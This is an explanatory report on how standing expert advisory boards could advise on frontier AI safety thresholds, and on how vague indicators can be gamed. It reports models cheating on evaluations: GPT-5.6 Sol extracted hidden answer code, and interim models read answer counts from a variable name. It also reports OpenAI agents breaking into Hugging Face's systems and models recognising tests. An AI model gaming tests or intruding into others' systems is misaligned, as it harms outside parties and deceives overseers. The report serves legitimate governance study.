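# Standing Expert Advisory Boards for Frontier AI Safety Decisions

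## What a standing expert advisory board is

A standing expert advisory board is a permanent group of specialists who see restricted information and advise an AI developer or a public authority on safety decisions. Medicine, nuclear power and biosecurity have had such boards for decades. Boards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, are few and recent. The closest match is the European Union's Scientific Panel, whose members can formally warn the EU's AI Office about a model.

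Four features set such a board apart. It outlasts any single case, so members who judged one model can compare it with the next. Members are chosen for their expertise, in virology or computer security for example, and do not represent a government or a shareholder. They see restricted information, meaning material that a developer or a state keeps from the public because it is commercially confidential, security-sensitive or dangerous to spread. They give advice, but the developer or authority that receives it (the addressee) makes the decision and is responsible if it turns out badly.

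### Neighbouring bodies

Auditors are the closest equivalent to a standing expert advisory board. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines the audit of a frontier developer as rigorous third-party verification of its safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep access to non-public information. Like board members, auditors are experts who see restricted material, and they may return every year. But an audit needs a claim or a standard to check against, so an auditor has little to report when no standard settles the matter or the standard itself looks wrong. Those are the cases in which a developer most needs a board. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover a company's safety decision-making, which would presumably include how it treats its board's advice.

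An evaluator runs tests or examines other people's tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a November 2026 agreement under which the research organisation's staff work at OpenAI for six weeks and study how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception and manipulation by its models. A board would want to read the evidence from such work. But the work has a fixed scope and an end date, and Transluce assesses the quality of the tests, not whether OpenAI should go ahead with a particular model.

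A committee of the board of directors makes decisions or prepares them for the other directors, who owe legal duties to the company and can dismiss its executives. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a borderline case. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* (October 2026) reports that the trust advises the company's leadership on major decisions about AI risk and can appoint a majority of the directors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects Anthropic's planned stock-market listing to put increasing pressure on this arrangement. The trust falls outside the definition because it can choose directors as well as give advice, though some of its daily work may resemble an advisory board's.

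In a stakeholder forum, members speak for those whom a decision affects, such as workers, customers or patients. Their authority comes from the people they represent, and they can usually work in public. The word "advisory" in a body's name is a poor guide to what the body does. Anthropic (2025) announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council of former senators and senior officials to find high-impact applications for the United States and its allies and to deepen partnerships with government. The company's description of the council's task did not include judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

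A one-off inquiry can draw on the same people as a standing board. In September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom named four experts to advise on the recommendations that his executive order on AI requires. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), a release from his office, lists the proposals under consideration, including independent verifiers inside AI companies and an emergency shutoff for frontier models. The four experts have one set of recommendations to work on and will not review later models, so they have no occasion to find out whether their advice held up.

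### Panels that summarise published science

The International AI Safety Report has an Expert Advisory Panel, which is easily confused with a standing expert advisory board. World leaders asked for the report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes itself as a synthesis of existing research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI and makes no specific policy recommendations. Its panel consists of nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations.

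The panel's powers are modest. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first report, under which members meet at least twice while it is being prepared and comment on drafts. The chair seeks consensus and decides if there is none. He also makes the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Members who still disagree with the near-final text may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave "technical feedback only".

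Judged by the four features, the panel is more or less standing, and it certainly does not make decisions. Its expertise is harder to assess because governments choose the members. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* includes both professors and officials. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, France its national coordinator for AI, and the United States a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition lists no American nominee. The panel's lack of restricted information plainly disqualifies it. Members comment on a survey of the scientific literature, and nothing in the procedures entitles them to a developer's unpublished test results. Developers also don't have to wait for the members' view before releasing a model.

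Timing is a further difficulty. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (February 2026) notes that the report's team had already published an interim update in October 2025 and argued that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. A second body, set up by the UN General Assembly, has tried to work faster. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presents the first thematic brief by its 40 experts. The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The experts published it in September in an advance unedited version, so a panel of this sort can evidently address a single event within months. But the brief came after the incident and was meant for world leaders gathering in New York, whereas a standing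 board would have had a chance to advise OpenAI before the evaluation started.

### Frontier models, safety frameworks and thresholds

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Brundage and colleagues define "near" as no more than a year behind the state of the art. A model can therefore lose frontier status without changing, as more capable models appear. A model's frontier status is also a poor guide to how useful it is. In December 2026, for example, the newsletter writer thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197* but continued to work mostly with a rival, Claude Opus 5.5.

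A safety framework is a developer's public statement of which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR cites a California law, Senate Bill 53, that now requires large developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use.

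A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a stated action is due. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability is typical. A model reaches it when it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could have given them. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it releases the model.

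Nobody can observe that capability directly without letting novices try to build a weapon, so developers rely on indicators, which are observable evidence of whether a threshold has been crossed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public benchmark of laboratory questions. Someone has to judge what such results imply about the threshold, since a high benchmark score could mean that a novice could now succeed in the lab or that the model is good at exams.

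Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk, and METR distinguishes two main kinds. Information security protects the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who wants to run a copy of the model needs them. Deployment measures limit what users can do with the model, for example by restricting access or training it to refuse certain requests. A board may therefore have to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards are good enough.

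### Where in a model's life a board can advise

A frontier model begins with a large training run, which takes a great deal of computing power and money. Before the run starts, the developer can ask the board whether the model is likely to cross a threshold during training and, if so, whether the safeguards it would then need are ready. OpenAI's framework has a higher threshold, "Critical", that calls for safeguards during development, whatever the company's plans for release. Eight of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain conditions for halting development. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026), a newsletter and so a secondary source, reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR, an outside evaluator, is to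 examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards.

The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff work with the model, perhaps for months, and may set it to write code or run experiments for its successor. A framework whose thresholds apply only at public release does not cover this period. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise even when a company never deploys a model externally, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation inside OpenAI at the time. At this stage, the board considers which tasks and what access the staff may give the model, and under what monitoring. Linford reports that Anthropic has asked Congress to consider a related rule, an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. A board could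 use such a wait to examine the model if it had access.

Release is the familiar decision point, and nine of the twelve frameworks have conditions for halting deployment. The board must judge from the evidence whether the model is above or below the threshold, and whether the proposed safeguards would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The evidence is often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Whether a risk has been ruled out depends on how much doubt is tolerable, and two competent groups might judge that differently. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection. A board that receives a reassuring score should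 therefore also ask how the testers obtained it.

After a later incident, the developer or authority can revisit the matter and ask whether the earlier advice was wrong, whether to restrict or withdraw the model, and whether the threshold was at fault or only the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors do extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents, since an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A board's advice can surely become outdated in the same way. It would make sense for members to record, when they give advice, which new facts should prompt them to review it.

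A developer can also consult its board when no particular model is under review. All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, and a developer that plans to change a threshold can ask its board first. A standing board has an advantage here over anyone who joins for a single release, because its members remember the cases that the old threshold handled badly.

### Five design questions

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, examined how an AI company could set up a board that reduces the risks from its systems. An ethics board in their sense may also take binding decisions, so it is a wider notion than an advisory board, but their five questions carry over:

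1. What responsibilities does the board have?
2. What is its legal structure?
3. Who sits on it?
4. How does it make decisions, and do they bind the company?
5. What resources does it need?

The board's responsibilities affect thresholds most directly. Its charter must specify whether members advise on threshold crossings, threshold changes, or both, and whether they may raise concerns unprompted. If they may only answer questions, a developer can avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it.

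The decision rule matters nearly as much. If a board of twelve needs a two-thirds majority to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, five doubters can block the finding, and the developer may treat the lack of a finding as permission. If the board instead needs that majority to declare that the model is still below the threshold, five worried members can cause a delay. An advisory board's decisions are by definition not binding, but that leaves open what response the addressee owes the board.

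A board's resources include money and staff, but for decisions about thresholds the scarce resource is information. Members who see only the developer's summary of its tests can comment on little beyond that summary. The choice of members also matters, because a board without a biologist will struggle with a threshold about pathogens. Legal structure affects how well members can read the evidence less than it affects what happens to them if they read it unfavourably. Managers can dissolve an internal board whenever they like, while an external board is safer from them but depends more on what the company chooses to share.

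Schuett and colleagues posted their paper in April 2023, five months before the first safety framework appeared. None of their five questions covers how a board should tell that a model has crossed a threshold. A company could answer all five sensibly and still have board members who cannot agree on what a test result means.

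## Why thresholds need judgement, and how vague indicators are gamed

Board members can disagree about a test result partly because some thresholds leave more to interpretation than others. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thresholds for computing power, capability and risk.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts, and an outsider can check it against hardware records. But compute is only loosely related to danger, because a better training method can produce the same capability with less of it. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues disagreed about the role of compute thresholds,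 but widely agreed that nobody should decide from compute alone that a system poses an unacceptable risk.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a known pathogen. Schuett and colleagues also include the mitigations that would be adequate, though they note that some people use the term for the capability alone. If no mitigation would make the capability acceptable, they use the term "red line".

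A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A developer might, for instance, accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that its model causes an accident with a thousand deaths. This kind of threshold most directly reflects what people care about, but it is the hardest to measure because no such accidents have happened from which to estimate their frequency. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets no numerical limit on the probability of such harm and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

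In principle the three can work together. A developer could use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, decide how much risk it will accept, identify which capabilities would exceed that risk, and then choose tests for those capabilities. Only the tests produce a score, and relating that score to the risk requires an argument about what the score means.

### The argument for expert judgement

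The case for giving a board a part in that argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can fully reduce the important thresholds to measurements.
2. Someone must therefore interpret the evidence.
3. The developer has an interest in the answer.
4. So independent experts should take part.

OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is very hard to measure, even though it contains numbers.

### OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement

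OpenAI defines self-improvement as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. A model is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research and development. The framework has two indicators for this, and either is enough. The leading indicator, which should appear early, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model has already caused a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and has kept up this pace "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its earlier models, as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

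If "several" means three months, then before the lagging indicator was met OpenAI would make fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace in that time, or forty-five months' worth if it means nine.

A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes this complaint. It takes "several" to mean six months and concludes that roughly three years of progress would accumulate before OpenAI had to stop. At a fivefold speed-up, six months would produce two and a half years of progress, so the estimate is slightly high, but the point holds. The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to judge whether two improvements are equivalent, or offer a benchmark or method for recognising a superhuman research scientist. According to the post, Anthropic used a twofold speed-up where OpenAI uses a fivefold one.

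The threshold also depends on an uncertain baseline. Suppose some measure of AI progress now doubles every 2 months. If it used to double every 4.5 months, progress is 2.25 times as fast as before, less than half of what the threshold requires. If it used to double every 14.3 months, progress is 7.15 times as fast, well past the threshold. Both old figures are ends of a single 95 per cent confidence interval, which the post attributes to the research group Epoch. Two analysts who agree about the current rate could therefore disagree about whether OpenAI must halt. If the 2-month figure were as uncertain as the old one, with independent errors, the speed-up could range from about 1.8 to about 9 times.

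The interval measures something narrower than OpenAI's threshold does, so these numbers are not estimates of OpenAI's actual speed-up. According to the post, the interval belongs to Epoch's estimate of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training, or how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for the first stage of training. OpenAI's threshold concerns the improvement of finished models, and the author notes that recent gains have come from later stages, which researchers measure even less precisely. The author also suggests that a fivefold acceleration "might already be inside our measurement uncertainty", but the interval alone doesn't support that. Its ends differ by a factor of 3.2, so an error in the baseline could make steady progress look about three times faster, but not five. An analyst could probably tell that research had sped up a lot, but would find it much harder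 to establish whether it had sped up fivefold.

Some of the vagueness is only loose drafting. OpenAI could replace "several months" with "six months" and name the measure it will use without a board's help. The case for expert judgement has to rest on what would still be unclear after a competent redraft, which here is quite a lot. Someone must still judge whether a new model is as large an advance on its predecessor as o3 was on o1, and whether the model caused the speed-up or merely coincided with more staff and computing power.

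Exact numbers can also hide judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives precise cut-offs for several biology tests. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. The cut-off is an R² of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI writes that it found this cut-off difficult to set and drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts. The measured score is therefore interpreted against an opinion, though perhaps a well-informed one. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even the score is less direct evidence than it looks.

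### A fixed line on METR's time horizon

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes replacing that red line with a commitment to halt development when METR's 50 per cent time horizon passes two months, as evaluated by an independent body. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Two months is the time a good researcher might take, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. The post concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary but argues that making a concrete commitment in advance matters more than the exact figure.

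This is an improvement on "superhuman research-scientist agent", but the difficulty soon became clear. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

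| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Time left before a two-month line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | about 17 months |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 8 months |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – | a month at most |

The last column is calculated from METR's figures and the post's proposal. It counts two months of work as about 330 hours and assumes, as the post does, that the horizon doubles every 3.5 months. Under a fixed line, OpenAI would have had either almost a year and a half or almost no time left, even though the model and the tasks were the same.

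Each treatment has some justification. A model that steals the answer has not done the task, but it has displayed a skill that could be useful in research and dangerous elsewhere. Discarding the attempts avoids the question, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR had a fixed rule, its standard method of counting cheating as failure, which gave an answer of 11.3 hours. But it regarded none of the three results as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

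So the evaluators relied on judgement where the measurement failed. The proposed line also falls in a range that METR can't measure reliably with its current tasks, and a better set would need many tasks that take people weeks, which would be slow and expensive to build. Still, a numerical line narrows the dispute. A board could decide how to score cheating in an afternoon before the test, but it could spend much longer deciding what "superhuman" means.

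### Whether someone has to interpret the evidence

A developer could avoid interpreting results case by case by choosing a crude indicator, setting the threshold low and obeying it mechanically. It would sometimes halt for no good reason, but nobody could argue that a result over the threshold didn't count. This is a serious alternative, particularly where a missed crossing would be catastrophic and a false alarm would do much less harm. But someone must still use judgement to choose the indicator and decide how low to set the threshold. They would do so before anyone knows the result, when there is less pressure to reach a convenient answer.

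Rigid rules also cope badly with mixed evidence, such as the evidence on Astra's hacking ability. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. According to OpenAI, Astra built working exploits against a browser and the core of an operating system. Its first success against the browser took 29 hours, but experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. However, it solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on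 a fully hardened target.

The threshold's wording leaves unclear whether two targets count as "many" and how secure a target must be to count as "hardened". OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold. A stricter reader could have decided that it didn't, and further calculation would not have settled their disagreement.

### Whether the developer's interest matters

The Astra finding also counts against the claim that a developer's interest distorts its answer. OpenAI had commercial reasons to find that the model was below the threshold, but it found the opposite. One case doesn't prove much, but it does show that companies don't always deny crossing a line.

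A developer has reasons both to deny and to acknowledge that its system has crossed a threshold. It loses time and revenue if a threshold forces a delay, but it would also suffer from a disaster, a lawsuit or a scandal. Sometimes it benefits from appearing to have crossed a threshold, because investors and recruits like to hear that a company's systems are powerful. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

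The company's obligations after a crossing matter more. A model reaches the lower "High" threshold for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. The framework then requires OpenAI to have security controls of a High standard. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) records that the company was already treating its models as High in biology and cybersecurity. It therefore needed those controls anyway and had little to gain from staying below High in self-improvement. At Critical, it would have to halt development, so it would have a very strong interest in whether a model was judged to have crossed that threshold. A board with limited time should presumably look hardest at the thresholds that would place the heaviest demands on the company if crossed.

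This can happen without bad faith. In the survey, Schuett and colleagues found general agreement that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. Outsiders can't tell an honest finding that a model is safe from one shaped by the company's interests, which may be the best reason to involve people whose income doesn't depend on the result.

### What independent experts can add

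That reason supports having independent experts take part, but it doesn't show that they should decide. The self-improvement critique goes further and calls for independent bodies to determine whether a threshold has been crossed. An advisory board gives the developer an answer from people with less at stake, but the developer still makes the decision.

Independent experts can also be wrong. Observers of automated AI research have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same developments. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes some who expect fully automated research and a rapid acceleration of capabilities, and others who see a mundane extension of existing practice. A board drawn from only one of these camps would be rather predictable, even if it were independent of the developer. The people who know most about a developer's models also tend to work there, so a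 board may have to give up some knowledge to be independent.

Outside experts may also be less independent than they seem. METR worked on Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary it published. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. METR's verdict on the Critical threshold also relied on scores from OpenAI, so its reasoning was more independent than its evidence.

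Even so, METR's involvement was an advance. According to the critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 report without an external evaluator. The Astra system card names external evaluators for biology (SecureBio) and cybersecurity (Irregular), but again names none in its section on self-improvement capabilities. The threshold at which OpenAI would have the most to lose therefore gets the least regular outside scrutiny.

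The survey by Schuett and colleagues, published through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the broadest evidence on who should set thresholds. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and the 166 who took part rated their agreement with up to 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that multiple stakeholders should set thresholds and that neither AI companies nor governments should do so alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold, or on what a company should do after a breach beyond disclosing it and informing key stakeholders.

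This is decent support for outside participation but weaker support for an expert board in particular. The respondents were experts, who may be inclined to favour expertise. "Multiple stakeholders" also includes affected communities and civil society, who might contribute more to deciding how much risk is tolerable than to judging whether a test result shows a capability. The researchers acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds are appropriate and may have implied that they are, though some participants still doubted it.

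### How a developer can game an indicator

Gaming an assessment means arranging it to give the desired result without changing the model's capability. A developer can do this without lying. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi observed that the first version of the framework, from 2023, "relies upon honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics". The later version is more detailed but still leaves plenty of room for gaming.

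Vague wording lets OpenAI announce a "research intern" while its models remain below a threshold that uses the phrase "mid-career research engineer assistant", although both describe a machine that helps with research. In the month of the intern announcement, the Astra system card reported that the model had solved 32 of 41 real bugs (78.05 per cent) from OpenAI's research experiments, and that this was below the company's indicator for High self-improvement. These claims are compatible with each other, and with OpenAI's statement elsewhere that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today. But a company that drafts the threshold, names its own achievements and then compares the two has a good deal of control over the outcome. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee* (2025) compares what such policies permit with what they claim, and concludes that effective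 mitigation needs stronger governance than industry self-regulation.

The developer has even more leeway if it can choose which test result to report. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and each of five independent tests has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the developer must name one test beforehand, the model has a 20 per cent chance of passing. If the developer can run all five and report any one, it can report a pass unless every test detects the capability. The chance that all five detect it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so the developer can report an accurate passing result 67 per cent of the time, even though the model has the capability.

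Publishing all five results would prevent this, but the board would still need a rule for combining them. The table adds the assumption that each test raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when the capability is absent.

| Rule | Misses a real capability | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One test, named beforehand | 20% | 10% |
| Developer reports its favourite of five | 67% | 0.001% |
| Any one detection counts as a crossing | 0.03% | 41% |
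| At least three detections out of five | 6% | 0.9% |

A three-out-of-five rule does better than a single test on both counts, as long as everyone agrees on it in advance. The figures depend on the tests failing independently, but real tests often share a weakness. If all five miss the capability whenever one does, the developer gains nothing by choosing among them, and the extra tests add no protection.

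Developers have similar freedom in how they score a test. On a set of questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33 per cent, well below OpenAI's cut-off of 80 per cent. But it refused to answer many of the questions, and counting those refusals as successes raises the score to 90 per cent. OpenAI published both scores and cautiously treated the model as above the cut-off, but a developer could have published only the lower score and reported the model as below it.

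Timing can also decide the result. An early version of a model may fail a test that the finished version would pass, and outside users often get more from a model once they have built better tools around it. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. With the self-improvement threshold, a developer could also choose which months to count. Suppose research runs at five times the 2024 pace for three months, four times for one month and six times for another three. The average over the seven months is 5.3, above the threshold, but the pace never stays at five or more for longer than three months. The developer could argue either that this was sustained for several months or that it wasn't.

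The experts' answer also depends on how the developer words the question. A board member who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a model has crossed a threshold will say "probably not" if asked whether it has, and "no" if asked whether she can rule it out. The developer can quote the first answer to justify a release or the second to justify delay. When OpenAI considered Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, it used the cautious form and announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, but the framework does not require that form every time. A board can protect itself by writing the question into its charter, or by giving a probability along with its verdict.

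Most of the remedies involve committing early to a test, a version of the model, a scoring method, a question and a rule for combining results. An outside party can run the tests, and the developer can disclose every run, including abandoned ones. But tests become less useful over time. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, even at its lowest level of reasoning effort, so the test can't distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI suspects that Astra had also seen some of the flaws in training. If a developer had promised to use only that test for years, the promise would now be of little use.

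Boards therefore have to allow tests to be replaced, but replacing a test is also an opportunity for gaming. Running the old and new tests side by side at least once makes the change visible. OpenAI did something like this when it retired two biology tests with the Astra release. It published the model's results on both the old and new tests and explained what was wrong with the old ones. In one of them, some interim versions of the model had worked out from a variable name in the test environment how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI learned this by reading the transcripts, and a board that saw only the scores would have missed it. Full disclosure of runs also has a weakness, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a run is missing.

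### A threshold that nobody has to declare crossed

A developer can also leave an indicator's wording unchanged and decide for itself whether a model has met it. Under OpenAI's framework, automated tests of a model heading for deployment produce a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group may find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. Its finding is meant to reflect "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and it "may opt" to get independent expert opinion. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations.

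This routine suits a test of a model, but it suits the fivefold speed-up much less well because that concerns the company's research over many months. Someone would have to reconstruct the pace of research in 2024 and regularly compare the current pace with it, and nobody has that task under the section. OpenAI could therefore meet the lagging indicator without anyone there breaking a rule or noticing.

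Outside observers had a similar concern after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts were asking whether the company had already passed its own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. One argued that if the incident didn't count, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. At the time, OpenAI was treating its newest release, GPT-5.6, as High. OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it made its finding on Astra in September. The delay may have been entirely reasonable, since the company was testing a new model and had much to investigate. But the section on determinations does not require a new finding after an incident, so outsiders had no date by which they could expect an answer.

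Other developers leave themselves as much discretion or more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

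The low totals should be read with some care. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI and used that organisation's own published model of good risk management as the benchmark. They scored whether a commitment was present in the document, so a company gets no credit for good practice that it has not documented. Their comparison between companies is harder to dismiss. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

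Companies may also have a legal reason to draft vaguely. Stelling and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A violation would be much easier to prove if the framework said "halt if the score exceeds 60" than if it said "consider halting as appropriate". The law is meant to make companies keep their commitments, but it could also encourage them to make weaker ones.

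The simplest remedy is to require a named person or the board to declare, on fixed dates and after any serious incident, whether the model has crossed each threshold or the evidence is inconclusive. The charter would also specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, since otherwise the developer could say "we can't tell" and carry on as before. Defaulting to stricter safeguards gives the developer a reason to pay for better evidence. But it will also delay some harmless models, perhaps often, and a developer that resents the delays may press for easier thresholds. The declarations can also become a formality, signed every quarter without much thought.

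### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Medicine has long combined fixed rules with expert judgement. In a clinical trial, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians reviews the results while the trial is still running. The sponsor, which is the company or institute behind the trial, normally doesn't see those results. The committee can recommend stopping early because the treatment clearly works, clearly does harm or has no realistic chance of success, and the sponsor then decides.

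Checking a trial's results repeatedly creates a statistical problem similar to choosing among five tests. By the usual standard, a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing effective at a single look. If the committee looks five times at evenly spaced points and stops at the first good result, the chance rises to about 14 per cent. It would be 23 per cent if the looks were independent, but each one includes the patients from the last. Statisticians therefore set stricter boundaries before the trial begins. Under the commonly used O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, the committee can stop at the first of five looks only if a result that extreme would arise by chance no more than about five times in a million. By the last look, the limit rises to about 4 per cent.

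Committees treat these boundaries as guidance. They may let a trial continue past one if the side effects are still unclear or data are missing from several hospitals, and they may recommend stopping before one if patients are being harmed in a way nobody foresaw. In the Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial that began in the 1960s, deaths among men taking the cholesterol drug clofibrate were low enough at several early looks to pass the conventional 5 per cent standard for statistical significance. The committee knew how often repeated looks mislead, so it let the trial continue, and by the end the apparent benefit had disappeared.

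An AI board could work in much the same way. Before testing begins, it would agree with the developer on the tests, the scores that count as crossing the boundary and the action that follows by default. If a score crossed the boundary, the board would have to meet and make a finding. Members could depart from the boundary in either direction, but would have to record why, so that a later reader could see whether they departed more often when the developer was in a hurry. This would keep most of the protection of a fixed rule and leave room for a case like Sol's, where the standard method produced a number that the evaluators didn't believe.

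The analogy with trial committees is weaker when it comes to evidence. A trial has a control group and usually one main outcome, such as death, so a statistician can calculate how often a given stopping boundary will lead to the wrong decision. Nobody can yet do that for a cut-off of 0.60 on a protein test that rests on the opinions of 14 people. When a result is close, a trial committee can also wait for new information from more patients. A board reviewing a frontier model can ask for more tests, but they may share the faults of the earlier ones, and the developer will probably want an answer within weeks.

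## How a threshold should be revised

A clinical trial's monitoring committee can usually keep its original stopping boundaries because the trial ends after a few years. A safety framework has no end date, and the developer applies it to successive models. Anthropic revised its framework eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Some of those revisions fixed mistakes and others made the policy less demanding, but outsiders can't easily tell them apart, partly because developers use the word "update" for several different kinds of change.

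### Four kinds of change

Suppose a framework requires a strict filter on any model that gives novices meaningful help with a pathogen, and treats a score of 80 per cent on a laboratory quiz as evidence of such help. The developer can correct the indicator, for instance by replacing a quiz whose answers have leaked. It can move the threshold so that only help with new pathogens counts. It can change the required action by accepting a weaker filter. Or it can leave the framework unchanged and waive the filter for a single model.

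These acts need different justifications. Anyone who proposes a new quiz has to show that it measures the same ability better. Moving the threshold requires an argument about which abilities are dangerous. Changing the action requires an argument about how much protection is enough and what drawbacks it has. A waiver needs a reason that wouldn't apply equally to the next model.

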